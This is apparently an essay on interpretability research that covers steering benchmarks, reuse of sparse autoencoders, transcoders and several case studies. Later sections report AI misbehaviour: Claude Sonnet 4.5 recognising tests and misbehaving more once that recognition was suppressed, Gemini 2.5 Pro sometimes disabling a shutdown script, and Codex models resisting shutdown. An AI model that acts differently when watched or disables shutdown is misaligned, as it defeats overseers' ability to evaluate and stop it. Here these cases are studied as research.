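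The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so an answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If the concept is baseball and the prompt asks for a recipe, an excellent recipe that never mentions baseball scores 0, as does an enthusiastic account of a baseball match with no recipe. Scoring this way stops a method from winning by pushing the concept so hard that the text becomes incoherent.

Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* also lists the steering results. In April 2026 the standings at layer 20 of the two models included:

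| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| SAE with selected latents | – | 0.546 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Plain SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |

HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, leads the leaderboard with an average of 0.917, against 0.894 for prompting. But HyperSteer's average covers only two settings, while prompting's covers four. On the same two settings, prompting averages 0.903. HyperSteer also had the advantage of training on the concepts in the test. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934 on new concepts, and that prompting beat it on both models.

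Jin and colleagues' own method, FLAS, is a small network that moves an activation in several steps towards a concept described in words. On new concepts, it scored 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger one, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Jin and colleagues call it the first learned method to beat prompting consistently. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which appeared the same month, also reports beating prompting on both models. FLAS's lead on the larger model is only 0.022, and their confidence interval for the smaller model is about ±0.045, so a lead of that size could be chance.

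Other results from 2026 vary with the models and concepts. Prompting no longer wins every comparison, but it is still very hard to beat. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a new steering method beat prompting on two models but clearly lost on Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 0.905 and prompting scored 1.075. In *MAxBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that builds on AxBench, prompting scores 1.38 on AxBench's original measure and the next best method scores 0.75.

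AxBench corrected a mistaken belief about SAE steering. Before 2025, a paper could present the method as promising based on a few striking examples, but reviewers can now ask how it compares with a prompt. The benchmark has not discouraged people from inventing methods. Its leaderboard encourages new entries, and in May 2026 alone, at least three papers proposed another steering technique and tested it on AxBench.

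### What a high AxBench rank demonstrates

Prompting ranks near the top of the steering contest without using the model's internals. In the concept detection contest, a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in a text, averages 0.914 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. SAEs average 0.695, and the leader, a simple difference between average activations, gets 0.942. Stanford NLP is right to include such baselines because they show when access to the model's activations gives a method no advantage, but they also show that a high rank does not require knowing how the model works.

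Training on the benchmark's own material also helps. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on up to 16,000 concepts from AxBench. On new concepts, it did worse than prompting when trained on 1,900 concepts and better when trained on 5,500, and it was still improving at 16,000. FLAS does generalise, but the new concepts came from the same collection, and the tests used the same kind of instructions and the same judge.

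FLAS yielded one modest claim about models. When Jin and colleagues allowed one step instead of three, the score fell from 1.015 to 0.837, and they argue that activations have to follow a curved path to reach a concept. If this holds up, it is a finding about how the models represent concepts, but FLAS would have had the same rank without it.

A low rank can also understate what a method can do. SAEs do much better with carefully chosen latents. On Gemma-2-9B, this selection raised their score from 0.191 to 0.546 without any change to the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and also chose a steering strength for each latent separately. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, although prompting still did better. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage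 because these models were trained to follow instructions.

The objection is fair if the aim is to judge what SAEs have learned, but someone who only needs to steer a model has no reason to care why prompting works. Jørgensen and Hansen's test also has its own bias in favour of SAEs, because it keeps only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. It therefore examines an SAE on topics for which the SAE has a good latent, while AxBench sets the topics in advance.

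The meaning of a score depends on details that leaderboards leave out. AxBench chooses the steering strength on one set of instructions and reports the result on another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) takes the best score over all strengths, with no minimum standard for fluency. In a separate test, it imposed a minimum for fluency and instruction-following, and when that minimum rose above 1.2, the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. The paper also reports that unsteered models score about 0.16 to 0.17 on its concepts, close to the 0.165 average for plain SAEs on the AxBench leaderboard. The models and concepts differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that some of the low scores on the leaderboard reflect hardly any steering.

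### Ranking methods that find circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, tests something closer to explaining a model. Its main contest ranks methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

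Each method gives every connection a score for importance. The evaluators keep the highest-scoring connections, replace the signals through all the others with signals from a different sentence, and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = (performance of the circuit − performance with everything replaced) / (performance of the full model − performance with everything replaced)

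Suppose the full model scores 4 on a task and scores 0 when every connection is replaced. If it scores 3 when only the top 1 per cent of connections are kept, that circuit has a faithfulness of 0.75. The evaluators repeat this for circuits of several sizes, so a method does well if even its small circuits include the important connections.

In the results published with the benchmark, the methods that found circuits best either estimate each connection's effect from gradients or learn which connections to switch off. A separate contest tests whether methods can locate a particular variable in a model's activations, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A supervised method won, and SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons, which adds to the negative results about SAEs from other kinds of test.

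A high rank here requires a true claim about a model: that certain connections are enough for a certain task. AxBench requires less. But the claim is only a list of connections, and a method can produce it automatically without anyone working out what they compute. The organisers also chose the tasks, and researchers had already studied some of them in detail. To explain a winning circuit, someone would have to say what each part does and test that by experiment, but this work earns no points on the leaderboard.

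## How often are proposed interpretability tools used again?

Critics of interpretability research suspect that most methods that top a benchmark are never used by anyone on a problem of their own, but nobody has measured this directly. The best available study, which relies largely on citations, found that other researchers often cite interpretability work and value it, though they mostly take ideas from it. Thinner evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that people who apply interpretability usually choose simpler methods, and that the availability of trained SAEs matters a good deal to those who do use them.

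### Four kinds of use

Suppose the team publishes its new SAE variant, and four papers cite it within a year. The first mentions it in a sentence about recent SAE designs. The second proposes another variant and includes a table showing that the newer one performs better. In the third, researchers use the team's variant to study why a model forwards certain emails. The fourth is by an engineer who has no interest in interpretability and built the team's variant into a fraud filter.

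A citation database records four citations, but only the last two papers used the variant to learn or do something, and only the engineer's purpose came from outside the field. If every variant served only as a baseline for the next one, they would all still have respectable citation counts. Counts can also miss real use, since an engineer at a bank may never publish.

A tool's citation count combines citations from different kinds of papers. Gemma Scope is a collection of free sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google DeepMind (2024) released for its Gemma 2 models. The papers that cite it include *ReSAE* (2026), which proposes a new SAE variant; *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which is about evaluating SAEs; and a survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

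Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, labels citations as background, use of methods or comparison of results. These labels help, but "use of methods" covers both the study of the email model and the fraud filter. Telling them apart also requires knowing the citing paper's field.

### Citations and opinions up to 2024

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) combined citation data with a survey. Its citation graph contains the papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), along with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. It has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. A classifier assigned subjects to papers published elsewhere, using their titles and abstracts. Its accuracy was 78 and 88 per cent on two test sets, so the figures on who cites whom are approximate.

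A random interpretability and analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year (50 per cent would mean no difference). Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, which was not unusual among the conferences' tracks.

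The survey was also favourable to interpretability research. Of 138 respondents, 61 per cent did not work on interpretability, but 133 considered it important. Among those who did not work on it, 60 per cent said it gave them research ideas, and 65 per cent said it changed how they thought about models' capabilities and limitations. Most respondents agreed that progress in NLP would have been slower but still possible without it.

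People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that they may be judging the average paper, while people outside the field have read mainly the influential ones. Respondents also chose to take part, so people who find the subject useless may have skipped the survey.

The evidence of practical use is weaker. Influential interpretability papers are cited most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often for comparison. Highly cited papers on other subjects are cited most often for their methods. Survey respondents also saw less value in interpretability for engineering large language models than for the other four subfields they rated, and 31 per cent called it unimportant for that work.

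Mosbach and colleagues then annotated 556 papers by hand, including the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability. According to Semantic Scholar's labels, 28 of those 50 had not drawn heavily on any interpretability paper. They conclude that the most influential NLP work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. This conclusion seems slightly harsh, because the other 22 did draw heavily on such work.

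Another 456 of the annotated papers came from outside interpretability but drew heavily on one of the field's ten most cited papers. Over a third of these 456 papers proposed new methods, so interpretability research does sometimes help people build things. But this share is weak evidence of how often a typical interpretability paper leads to new methods, because the sample contains only work strongly influenced by those ten.

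These researchers often borrowed findings or datasets rather than tools for looking inside a model. Some designed new ways of prompting after reading an analysis of how the examples in a prompt affect the answer. Others used datasets for measuring stereotypes in their work on reducing bias. The study's broad definition counts such datasets as interpretability and analysis. A paper at these two conferences could become influential without proposing a new method. Of the 50 most cited interpretability papers, 40 per cent were about analysis and 26 per cent proposed new methods.

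Orgad and colleagues, who include Marius Mosbach, later summarised the 2024 study as showing that interpretability's impact is mostly conceptual, and that most citations do not credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The study itself is more positive and describes a "great impact on NLP". Both descriptions fit the data reasonably well, because an idea can change what researchers try next without giving them a tool to use.

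The study cannot settle whether people reuse SAEs. Its conference papers end in 2023, the year researchers first applied SAEs to language models, and its survey closed in June 2024, before Gemma Scope came out. Its starting set of papers also left out ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, as well as the forums and company websites where much of this work appears.

### What applied papers use

No later study appears to have repeated these measurements for SAEs. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms, at three venues in 2025, after the number grew by a factor of 3.7. This count measures how much researchers publish, and some of those papers may propose tools that nobody has used.

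Zhang and colleagues provide something closer to a measurement of use. Their survey covers papers that apply mechanistic interpretability to make models safer, more capable or more efficient, and a table records the main part of the model that each paper works with. A hand count of the table gives 233 papers:

| Main object of study | Papers |
|---|---|
| Residual stream (the activation passed from layer to layer) | 84 |
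| Attention and feed-forward layers together | 37 |
| Attention alone | 36 |
| Single neurons | 35 |
| SAE latents | 18 |
| Feed-forward layers alone | 12 |
| Token embeddings | 11 |

Single neurons appear about twice as often as SAE latents, although researchers developed SAEs largely because neurons are hard to interpret. More than half of the papers on the residual stream steer the model by adding or subtracting a direction, which usually doesn't require an SAE.

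The totals put SAEs at a disadvantage because some of the papers date from before 2023. Roughly a quarter of the safety papers listed for 2025 work mainly with SAE latents, but none of the 99 papers on bias, personas and efficiency do. The sample is only illustrative because it depends on what the survey's search found, but the search is unlikely to have missed SAE papers in particular, since "Sparse Autoencoder" was one of the search terms. The table also assigns each paper to only one object, so it doesn't count SAEs that played a supporting role.

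### Do released weights matter more than scores?

The table does not record whose SAEs the 18 papers used. Among four papers that study SAEs themselves, Kantamneni et al. and Yin et al. used SAEs that others had released, while Korznikov et al. and Wang et al. trained their own. Because of their focus on SAEs, these papers are at best weak evidence of what applied researchers do.

Applied researchers have a good economic reason to use whatever tools are available. When Gemma Scope was released, the technology news site Synced (2024) reported that the cost of training a full suite of SAEs had largely confined their research applications to industry. Gemma Scope's main release contained over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents, and covered every layer of two Gemma 2 models.

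*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the larger successor to Gemma Scope, describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has 12 SAEs, covering three locations, two widths and two levels of sparsity, not counting the versions for chat models or the transcoders. A doctoral student could hardly train all of these for one paper.

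Software makes released SAEs even easier to use. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows how to load one in a few lines of code with SAELens, an open-source library. The website Neuronpedia displays latents with descriptions and the texts that activate them. A researcher can use it to check, for example, whether a model has a latent for gift cards before writing any code.

Someone who studies Gemma 3 probably values this convenience more than slightly better reconstruction. A newer variant that explains 1 per cent more variance is no use to them if it exists for only one layer of GPT-2.

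Scores still matter to the people who build the suites. McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU partly because they considered its trade-off between sparsity and fidelity slightly better than that of other designs. They also used Matryoshka training, which is valued mainly for improving latents rather than reconstruction. A variant's score can therefore determine which design hundreds of later users get, but only if the variant is ready when someone chooses the design for the next suite. Yin and colleagues' Rational SAE depends less on this timing because it can upgrade existing SAEs in minutes.

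Comparing two designs with similar scores could test how much availability affects reuse. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct activations about equally well, but Gemma Scope provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, while SAEBench provides BatchTopK SAEs for only one middle layer. If applied papers on Gemma overwhelmingly use JumpReLU, reconstruction scores cannot explain the preference. Papers that need only that middle layer would be the best control, since both designs are available there.

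SAE studies often use Gemma or Llama 3.1 8B, both of which have free suites of trained SAEs. These suites may attract research, but developers are also more likely to release them for models that researchers already like, so comparisons between models require care.

Some uses of SAEs don't depend on suites such as Gemma Scope. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 SAE studies, including one on LangSAE, a system that removes information about language from text embeddings so that a search can match documents by meaning across languages. Gemma Scope would not have helped, because its SAEs fit only Gemma's activations. The researchers reused the general technique for a goal from outside interpretability.

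### Why people outside the field seldom adopt these methods

Using an interpretability method requires understanding the model's internals and learning specialised libraries. Orgad and colleagues argue that outsiders rarely make this effort, particularly when there is an easier way to get the same result. A bank's fraud department, for example, would have to decide which layer to examine, which latents to trust and how to check that the labels are right.

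Most methods also need direct access to a model's weights and activations. If the bank rents its model from a company that provides only text answers, its engineers cannot use an SAE even if they know how. Orgad and colleagues point out that the powerful proprietary models that motivate much of the safety research are closed to most of the people who develop these methods. The companies that own the models can still use these methods, as Anthropic did in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

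Free suites of trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reduce the cost of using SAEs but do not remove it. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so the expense grows with the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues call computational cost a major barrier to wider adoption. A bank that picks a model without a suite has to pay to train its own SAEs. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive suites remain costly compared with probes and steering vectors.

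Those simpler techniques often work better too. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a benchmark in which researchers steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same calculation on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap, but a practical user would still pick the simpler method.

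Sometimes engineers can fix a problem without looking inside the model. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, gives an example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). People noticed from the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it had begun to flatter users excessively, and developers fixed this by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuit analysis or any other mechanistic method.

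Potts also blames researchers' choice of problems, criticising work that demonstrates a method on a toy problem "in the hope that someone else will use" it for something more important. The obstacles above make that unlikely. The inventors know their method best, and if they have not shown that it beats prompting on a real problem, other researchers have little reason to spend weeks testing it.

### Methods and ideas that did spread

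Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour, are a good example of a tool that other researchers took up. Orgad and colleagues describe how Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to find mislabelled training data, and how Agia and colleagues applied them to robots in 2025. The robotics team identified demonstrations that made its robots perform worse, and got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data. Eight years passed between those papers, which is a reason to be patient with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

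Potts recalls an older success from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a new way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it themselves to find a classifier with state-of-the-art results on ImageNet. They did not first have to persuade anyone else to try the method, and other researchers already cared about the benchmark.

In other cases, researchers took up a discovery rather than a tool. Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the same token will follow it again. According to Potts, their discovery led to better state-space models, a family of architectures that process text by updating a running summary. Orgad and colleagues credit it with influencing Mamba, one of the best known of these models. The designers needed to know what induction heads do, but did not need the tools used to find them.

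Probes and steering vectors spread partly because they are easy to try. An engineer can compute a direction from a few pairs of prompts and find out the same day whether it works better than prompting. Many forgotten techniques were also easy to try, so ease alone can't explain why these two spread.

The successes were all easy to connect to an existing goal. Influence functions identified data to delete, and induction heads showed designers what their architectures lacked. None of these accounts attributes adoption to a better score on a proxy metric such as reconstruction. However, the accounts come from people who were looking for successes, and Orgad and colleagues concede that their examples are a relatively small fraction of the literature.

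The discoveries that spread were also general ones, such as induction heads, which occur in many language models, so anyone designing an architecture could learn from them. A finding about one bank's email model could be just as true, but hardly anyone outside the bank would have a reason to cite it.

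## Do discoveries about models depend on new methods?

Some discoveries about language models depended on years of work on new methods, while others needed little more than a pair of prompts. A recent example of the first kind is Anthropic's 2025 evidence that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. That evidence came from a series of methods that began with transcoders, which had no practical use when they first appeared.

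### From transcoders to planned rhymes

An SAE can show that one latent is active in an early layer and another in a later layer, but not easily how the first affects the second, because the signal passes through layers of neurons whose response depends on everything else in the text. Researchers can suppress the early latent in a given text and watch the later one, but the result holds only for that text. In their 2024 paper on transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent. An experiment on one text cannot show whether English surnames would activate the later latent too.

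Because a transcoder's latents stand in for a whole layer of neurons, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is a simple product:

contribution = z × (d · e)

Here z is the earlier latent's activation, d is its decoder direction, and e is the later latent's encoder direction. If d · e is 0.5, the earlier latent contributes 2 to the later latent when z is 4, and 0.5 when z is 1. Only z depends on the text, so researchers can calculate d · e from the weights alone, and the same value describes the connection on every text.

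To test whether such connections are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what certain latents in GPT-2 small do without reading any text that activates them. They traced one latent back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations. They then read the text that activates it, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

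On the usual measures, transcoders did only slightly better than SAEs, if at all. Their trade-off between sparsity and fidelity was equal or better, but Dunefsky and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for transcoders and reused it for the SAEs. In a blind comparison, 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents seemed interpretable. The main advance was an analysis that SAEs did not allow, which a leaderboard for reconstruction would not have measured.

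In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a version that spans many layers. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and all later ones. If a¹ stands for the latents of layer 1, a² for those of layer 2 and so on, the predicted output of layer 3 is:

ŷ₃ = W₁₃a¹ + W₂₃a² + W₃₃a³

where W₁₃ holds the learned weights from layer 1's latents to layer 3's output. If several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, ordinary transcoders may need a latent for it in each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use just one. This makes the model's steps much easier to follow.

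The researchers draw these steps as an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents active on one prompt, with arrows showing how much each contributes to later latents and to the answer. A cross-layer transcoder is too inaccurate to replace the model alone. On test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, the largest one for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the model only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back what the transcoder misses on each prompt and copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The combination gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

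The graphs are still hard to read. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent, but it can leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People then group related latents by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million latents. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin, and the graph shows latents for Texas as an intermediate step. To check this in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California. Haiku then answered Sacramento.

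In the poetry study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. But the graph showed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these latents and activated one for "green", taken from another poem, the likely last word changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other token.

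This is good evidence of planning in that couplet, but weaker evidence of how often Haiku plans, because Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right latents. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

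### How much of the chain was necessary?

The attribution graph was mainly useful for suggesting a hypothesis the researchers had not expected. Once someone suspects that Haiku plans at the line break, they can test this with simpler methods. They could train a linear probe to predict the last word of the next line from the activation there, or replace that activation with one from a different poem and see whether the rhyme changes. Earlier work had already found signs of planning in language models, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, so the question could already be studied without transcoders.

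The cross-layer design may not have been essential either. Ameisen and colleagues consider it worth the considerable resources it requires, but they stress that ordinary transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, can still produce useful insights. The design can also hide steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model infers Texas from Dallas in one layer and Austin from Texas in a later one. A cross-layer latent for Dallas could write "Austin" straight into the later layer, so the transcoder would not need a latent for Texas. The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut, even though it omits a step that the model takes. Researchers therefore need to run tests on the model itself.

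The first transcoder paper could hardly have shown a practical application. Its largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and limited computing power had already restricted the comparison with SAEs. The researchers expected any impact to come indirectly, from later uses such as debugging unexpected behaviour.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" used transcoders to learn something about a model. It studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about the dates of a war, and found that a few transcoder latents in layer 10 fire on years in a certain range and make later years more likely. With fewer than 24 components, transcoder latents preserved this behaviour better than neurons did, though the paper also reports that performance dropped sharply when the 24th latent was added. Nobody needed this result for its own sake, but it gave other researchers a reason to think that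 transcoders could explain a computation.

The cross-layer paper appeared on the same day as the study of Haiku, so readers could judge the method by what researchers had found with it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that this is the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it enables. The rhyming result is a finding rather than an application, though, because it didn't solve a practical problem.

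Findings can also show which method the field needs next. The methods in both transcoder papers take attention patterns as given, so they can trace what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. When the 18-layer test model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" appeared to have little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it acted mainly through attention, an effect their graphs could not show. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs.

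### What the Sonnet 4.5 audit used

Google DeepMind's lead example of a practical success is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in the first section. In that audit, subtracting a direction associated with recognising tests exposed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda praises Anthropic for achieving this with "incredibly stupid methods".

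Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report released with the model, supports the main result but gives a more complicated account of the methods. The result comes from 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting files that incriminate it. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80 it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The auditors then tried subtracting 14 directions. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

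All 14 directions reduced the remarks about testing. Misbehaviour rose to as much as 8 to 9 per cent, though most directions gave 5 per cent or less and some gave none. As a control, the auditors subtracted ten random SAE directions of the same strength as the chosen latents, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

The effect also depended on the test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent, and on a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original 100 scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour therefore seems to be partly genuine and partly due to recognising tests.

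Google DeepMind's team fairly concludes that SAEs did not beat the simpler steering, but the audit was not designed to compare the two. Anthropic doesn't say which kind of direction worked better, and the auditors set the strengths of the two kinds differently. Eight cases of misbehaviour in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent, so small differences between directions mean little. In a separate set of longer automated audits, Anthropic singles out two directions for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. One was the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, and the other came from the prompts about fictional and real scenarios.

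Even when the two methods perform equally well, the prompts are the better choice for anyone who does not already have an SAE, because computing the direction takes very little computation. The SAE was useful earlier in the audit, when it was used to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Anthropic had trained it on a version from partway through the later stages of training. On the 100 scenarios, the latent for fake or suspicious content increased more than any other. The auditors measured it on the prompts alone, so the increase was not just a response to the model's own remarks about being tested.

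The audit concentrated on test recognition partly because of this comparison and partly because the model had begun to mention tests more often during training, which anyone could notice by reading its answers. The SAE therefore strengthened a suspicion that the transcripts had already raised. The ten latents that had increased most also included some for word fragments and JavaScript code, so people still had to decide which changes mattered.

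### Explaining resistance to shutdown

Google DeepMind's study of shutdown behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no access to the model's internals. The researchers gave the model a computer terminal and a series of maths problems. They told it that the system would shut down before it had finished the problems, and left a shutdown script it could access. Sometimes the model disabled the script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

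The team began by reading Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before acting, and found a more ordinary explanation for its apparent attempt to preserve itself. Gemini had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it could not do both. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

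The changed prompt is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. If Gemini had wanted to avoid shutdown for its own sake, clarifying which instruction took priority should not have been enough to stop it. A transcoder might have shown how the two instructions affected the model's behaviour, but the team only wanted to know whether that behaviour was as sinister as it looked, and applying elaborate methods to such a large model would have been expensive.

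The explanation may not extend to other models. Palisade, a research group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind's team suspects that models trained for coding may treat the script as another puzzle to solve, but cannot test this because it lacks access to the models' internals.

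### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In the shutdown study, researchers got their hypothesis from the model's chain of thought. When a model writes nothing helpful, they need another source of hypotheses, and SAEs may be a good one. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs have produced both disappointing and promising results because they are better at finding unknown concepts than at detecting a concept researchers have already chosen or steering the model towards it, which they do poorly.

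The bank's fraud department from the earlier sections could have either kind of problem. To catch emails that ask for gift cards, it can collect examples and train a linear probe. But it has no label to train on if it wants to know what successful impostors' emails have in common. An SAE can supply a list of candidate concepts, and the staff can check which are more common in the fraudulent emails.

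Peng and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a text than the original activation, so a classifier trained on the original has an advantage. For steering, the alternative to SAEs is prompting, which did well on AxBench. Neither classifiers nor prompting produces a list of concepts that researchers had not thought to look for.

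Peng and colleagues give two promising examples. One, by Movva and colleagues, looked for concepts that predict how much attention a news headline receives. The other, the study of Haiku, used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. Peng and colleagues count transcoders as close relatives of SAEs, which is reasonable for this argument. But they drew the distinction after seeing the results, from two studies on each side, and Movva, who is one of them, also helped write one of the positive studies. Nanda reports the same pattern in his own team's work, which gives the distinction some further support.

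One of his team's examples is the entity recognition work mentioned earlier, which used SAEs to find internal signals for whether a model knows facts about someone. Changing these signals affected whether the model said it didn't know an answer. This effect alone would prove little, because many directions can disrupt a model's answers in this way. The result is more convincing because the search that found the signals was not based on refusals to answer.

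A simpler method could probably have found a similar direction, such as sorting names according to whether the model answers questions about them correctly and comparing the two groups' average activations. But someone would first have to suspect that the activations reflect whether the model can answer correctly. The team thinks the work mattered more as evidence that SAEs are useful for exploration than for what it showed about false answers.

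Marks and colleagues' hidden-goal game from the first section is a firmer test because the right answer is known. SAEs helped the investigators extract the goal, but the investigators also had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to train the goal into the model. A good search of the dataset could have led to the same answer. An auditor of a real model would seldom have such a clue.

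Unexpected discoveries don't always require a new way to decompose a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of earlier language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to do so. This approach works when a neuron happens to have a single meaning, which is much rarer in the models that sparse autoencoders were designed for.

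### Why successes cannot settle how much to spend

In these cases, the new methods did most to suggest hypotheses, and simpler interventions often did the testing:

| Question | Where the hypothesis came from | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Haiku plan its rhymes? | Attribution graph | Changing latents at the line break |
| Does recognising tests change how Sonnet 4.5 behaves? | Transcripts and an SAE | Subtracting directions from SAEs and prompts |
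| Why did Gemini resist shutdown? | Chain of thought | Changing the prompt |
| Does a model track what it knows? | SAE | Changing the latents |

Only the rhyming study seems to have depended heavily on a recent method, and even there a lucky guess could have led to the same discovery without the graph. The shutdown study clearly did not need a recent method. In the other two studies, an SAE made the discovery easier but was not the only way to make it.

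These cases should not be used to decide how to divide funding between new and existing methods. People chose them because they had worked, and often to support an argument about how to do research. Google DeepMind's team says its preference for simple methods comes from many projects, not just the Sonnet audit, but outsiders cannot count the projects that failed. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually candid in estimating that their graphs helped on a quarter of prompts, but funders can't infer from this how many other new methods never explained anything, or what the same researchers would have found with probes and prompts.

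Today's simple tools were once new methods too. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of linear probes and similar classifiers to a series of papers from around 2015 to 2017. If the field had stopped funding work on methods before then, this simple baseline might not exist. That possibility justifies some work on new methods but no particular amount, since most of them will not become as widely used as linear probes.

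A fairer comparison would give several teams the same unexplained model behaviours, with the causes planted in advance. Some teams would have only transcripts, prompts and probes, while others could also use SAEs or attribution graphs. Counting correct explanations per month of work would show which tools are worth using now. The comparison would be less fair to early-stage methods. Transcoders would probably have lost in mid-2024, when there was no software for using them on large models and no one had experience with them.

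## Should a methods paper have to include a worked application?

If conferences had required in 2024 that every new interpretability method solve a practical problem, they would have had to reject the first transcoder paper, even though transcoders later helped researchers discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. A milder rule, requiring authors to use a new method to answer some question other than how well it scores on its own metrics, would probably have allowed the paper. Neither of the two fullest proposals for reform goes as far as the strict rule. But even the milder rule needs careful wording, because authors could satisfy a loose version without showing that their method is useful.

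### Judging work by what people can do with it

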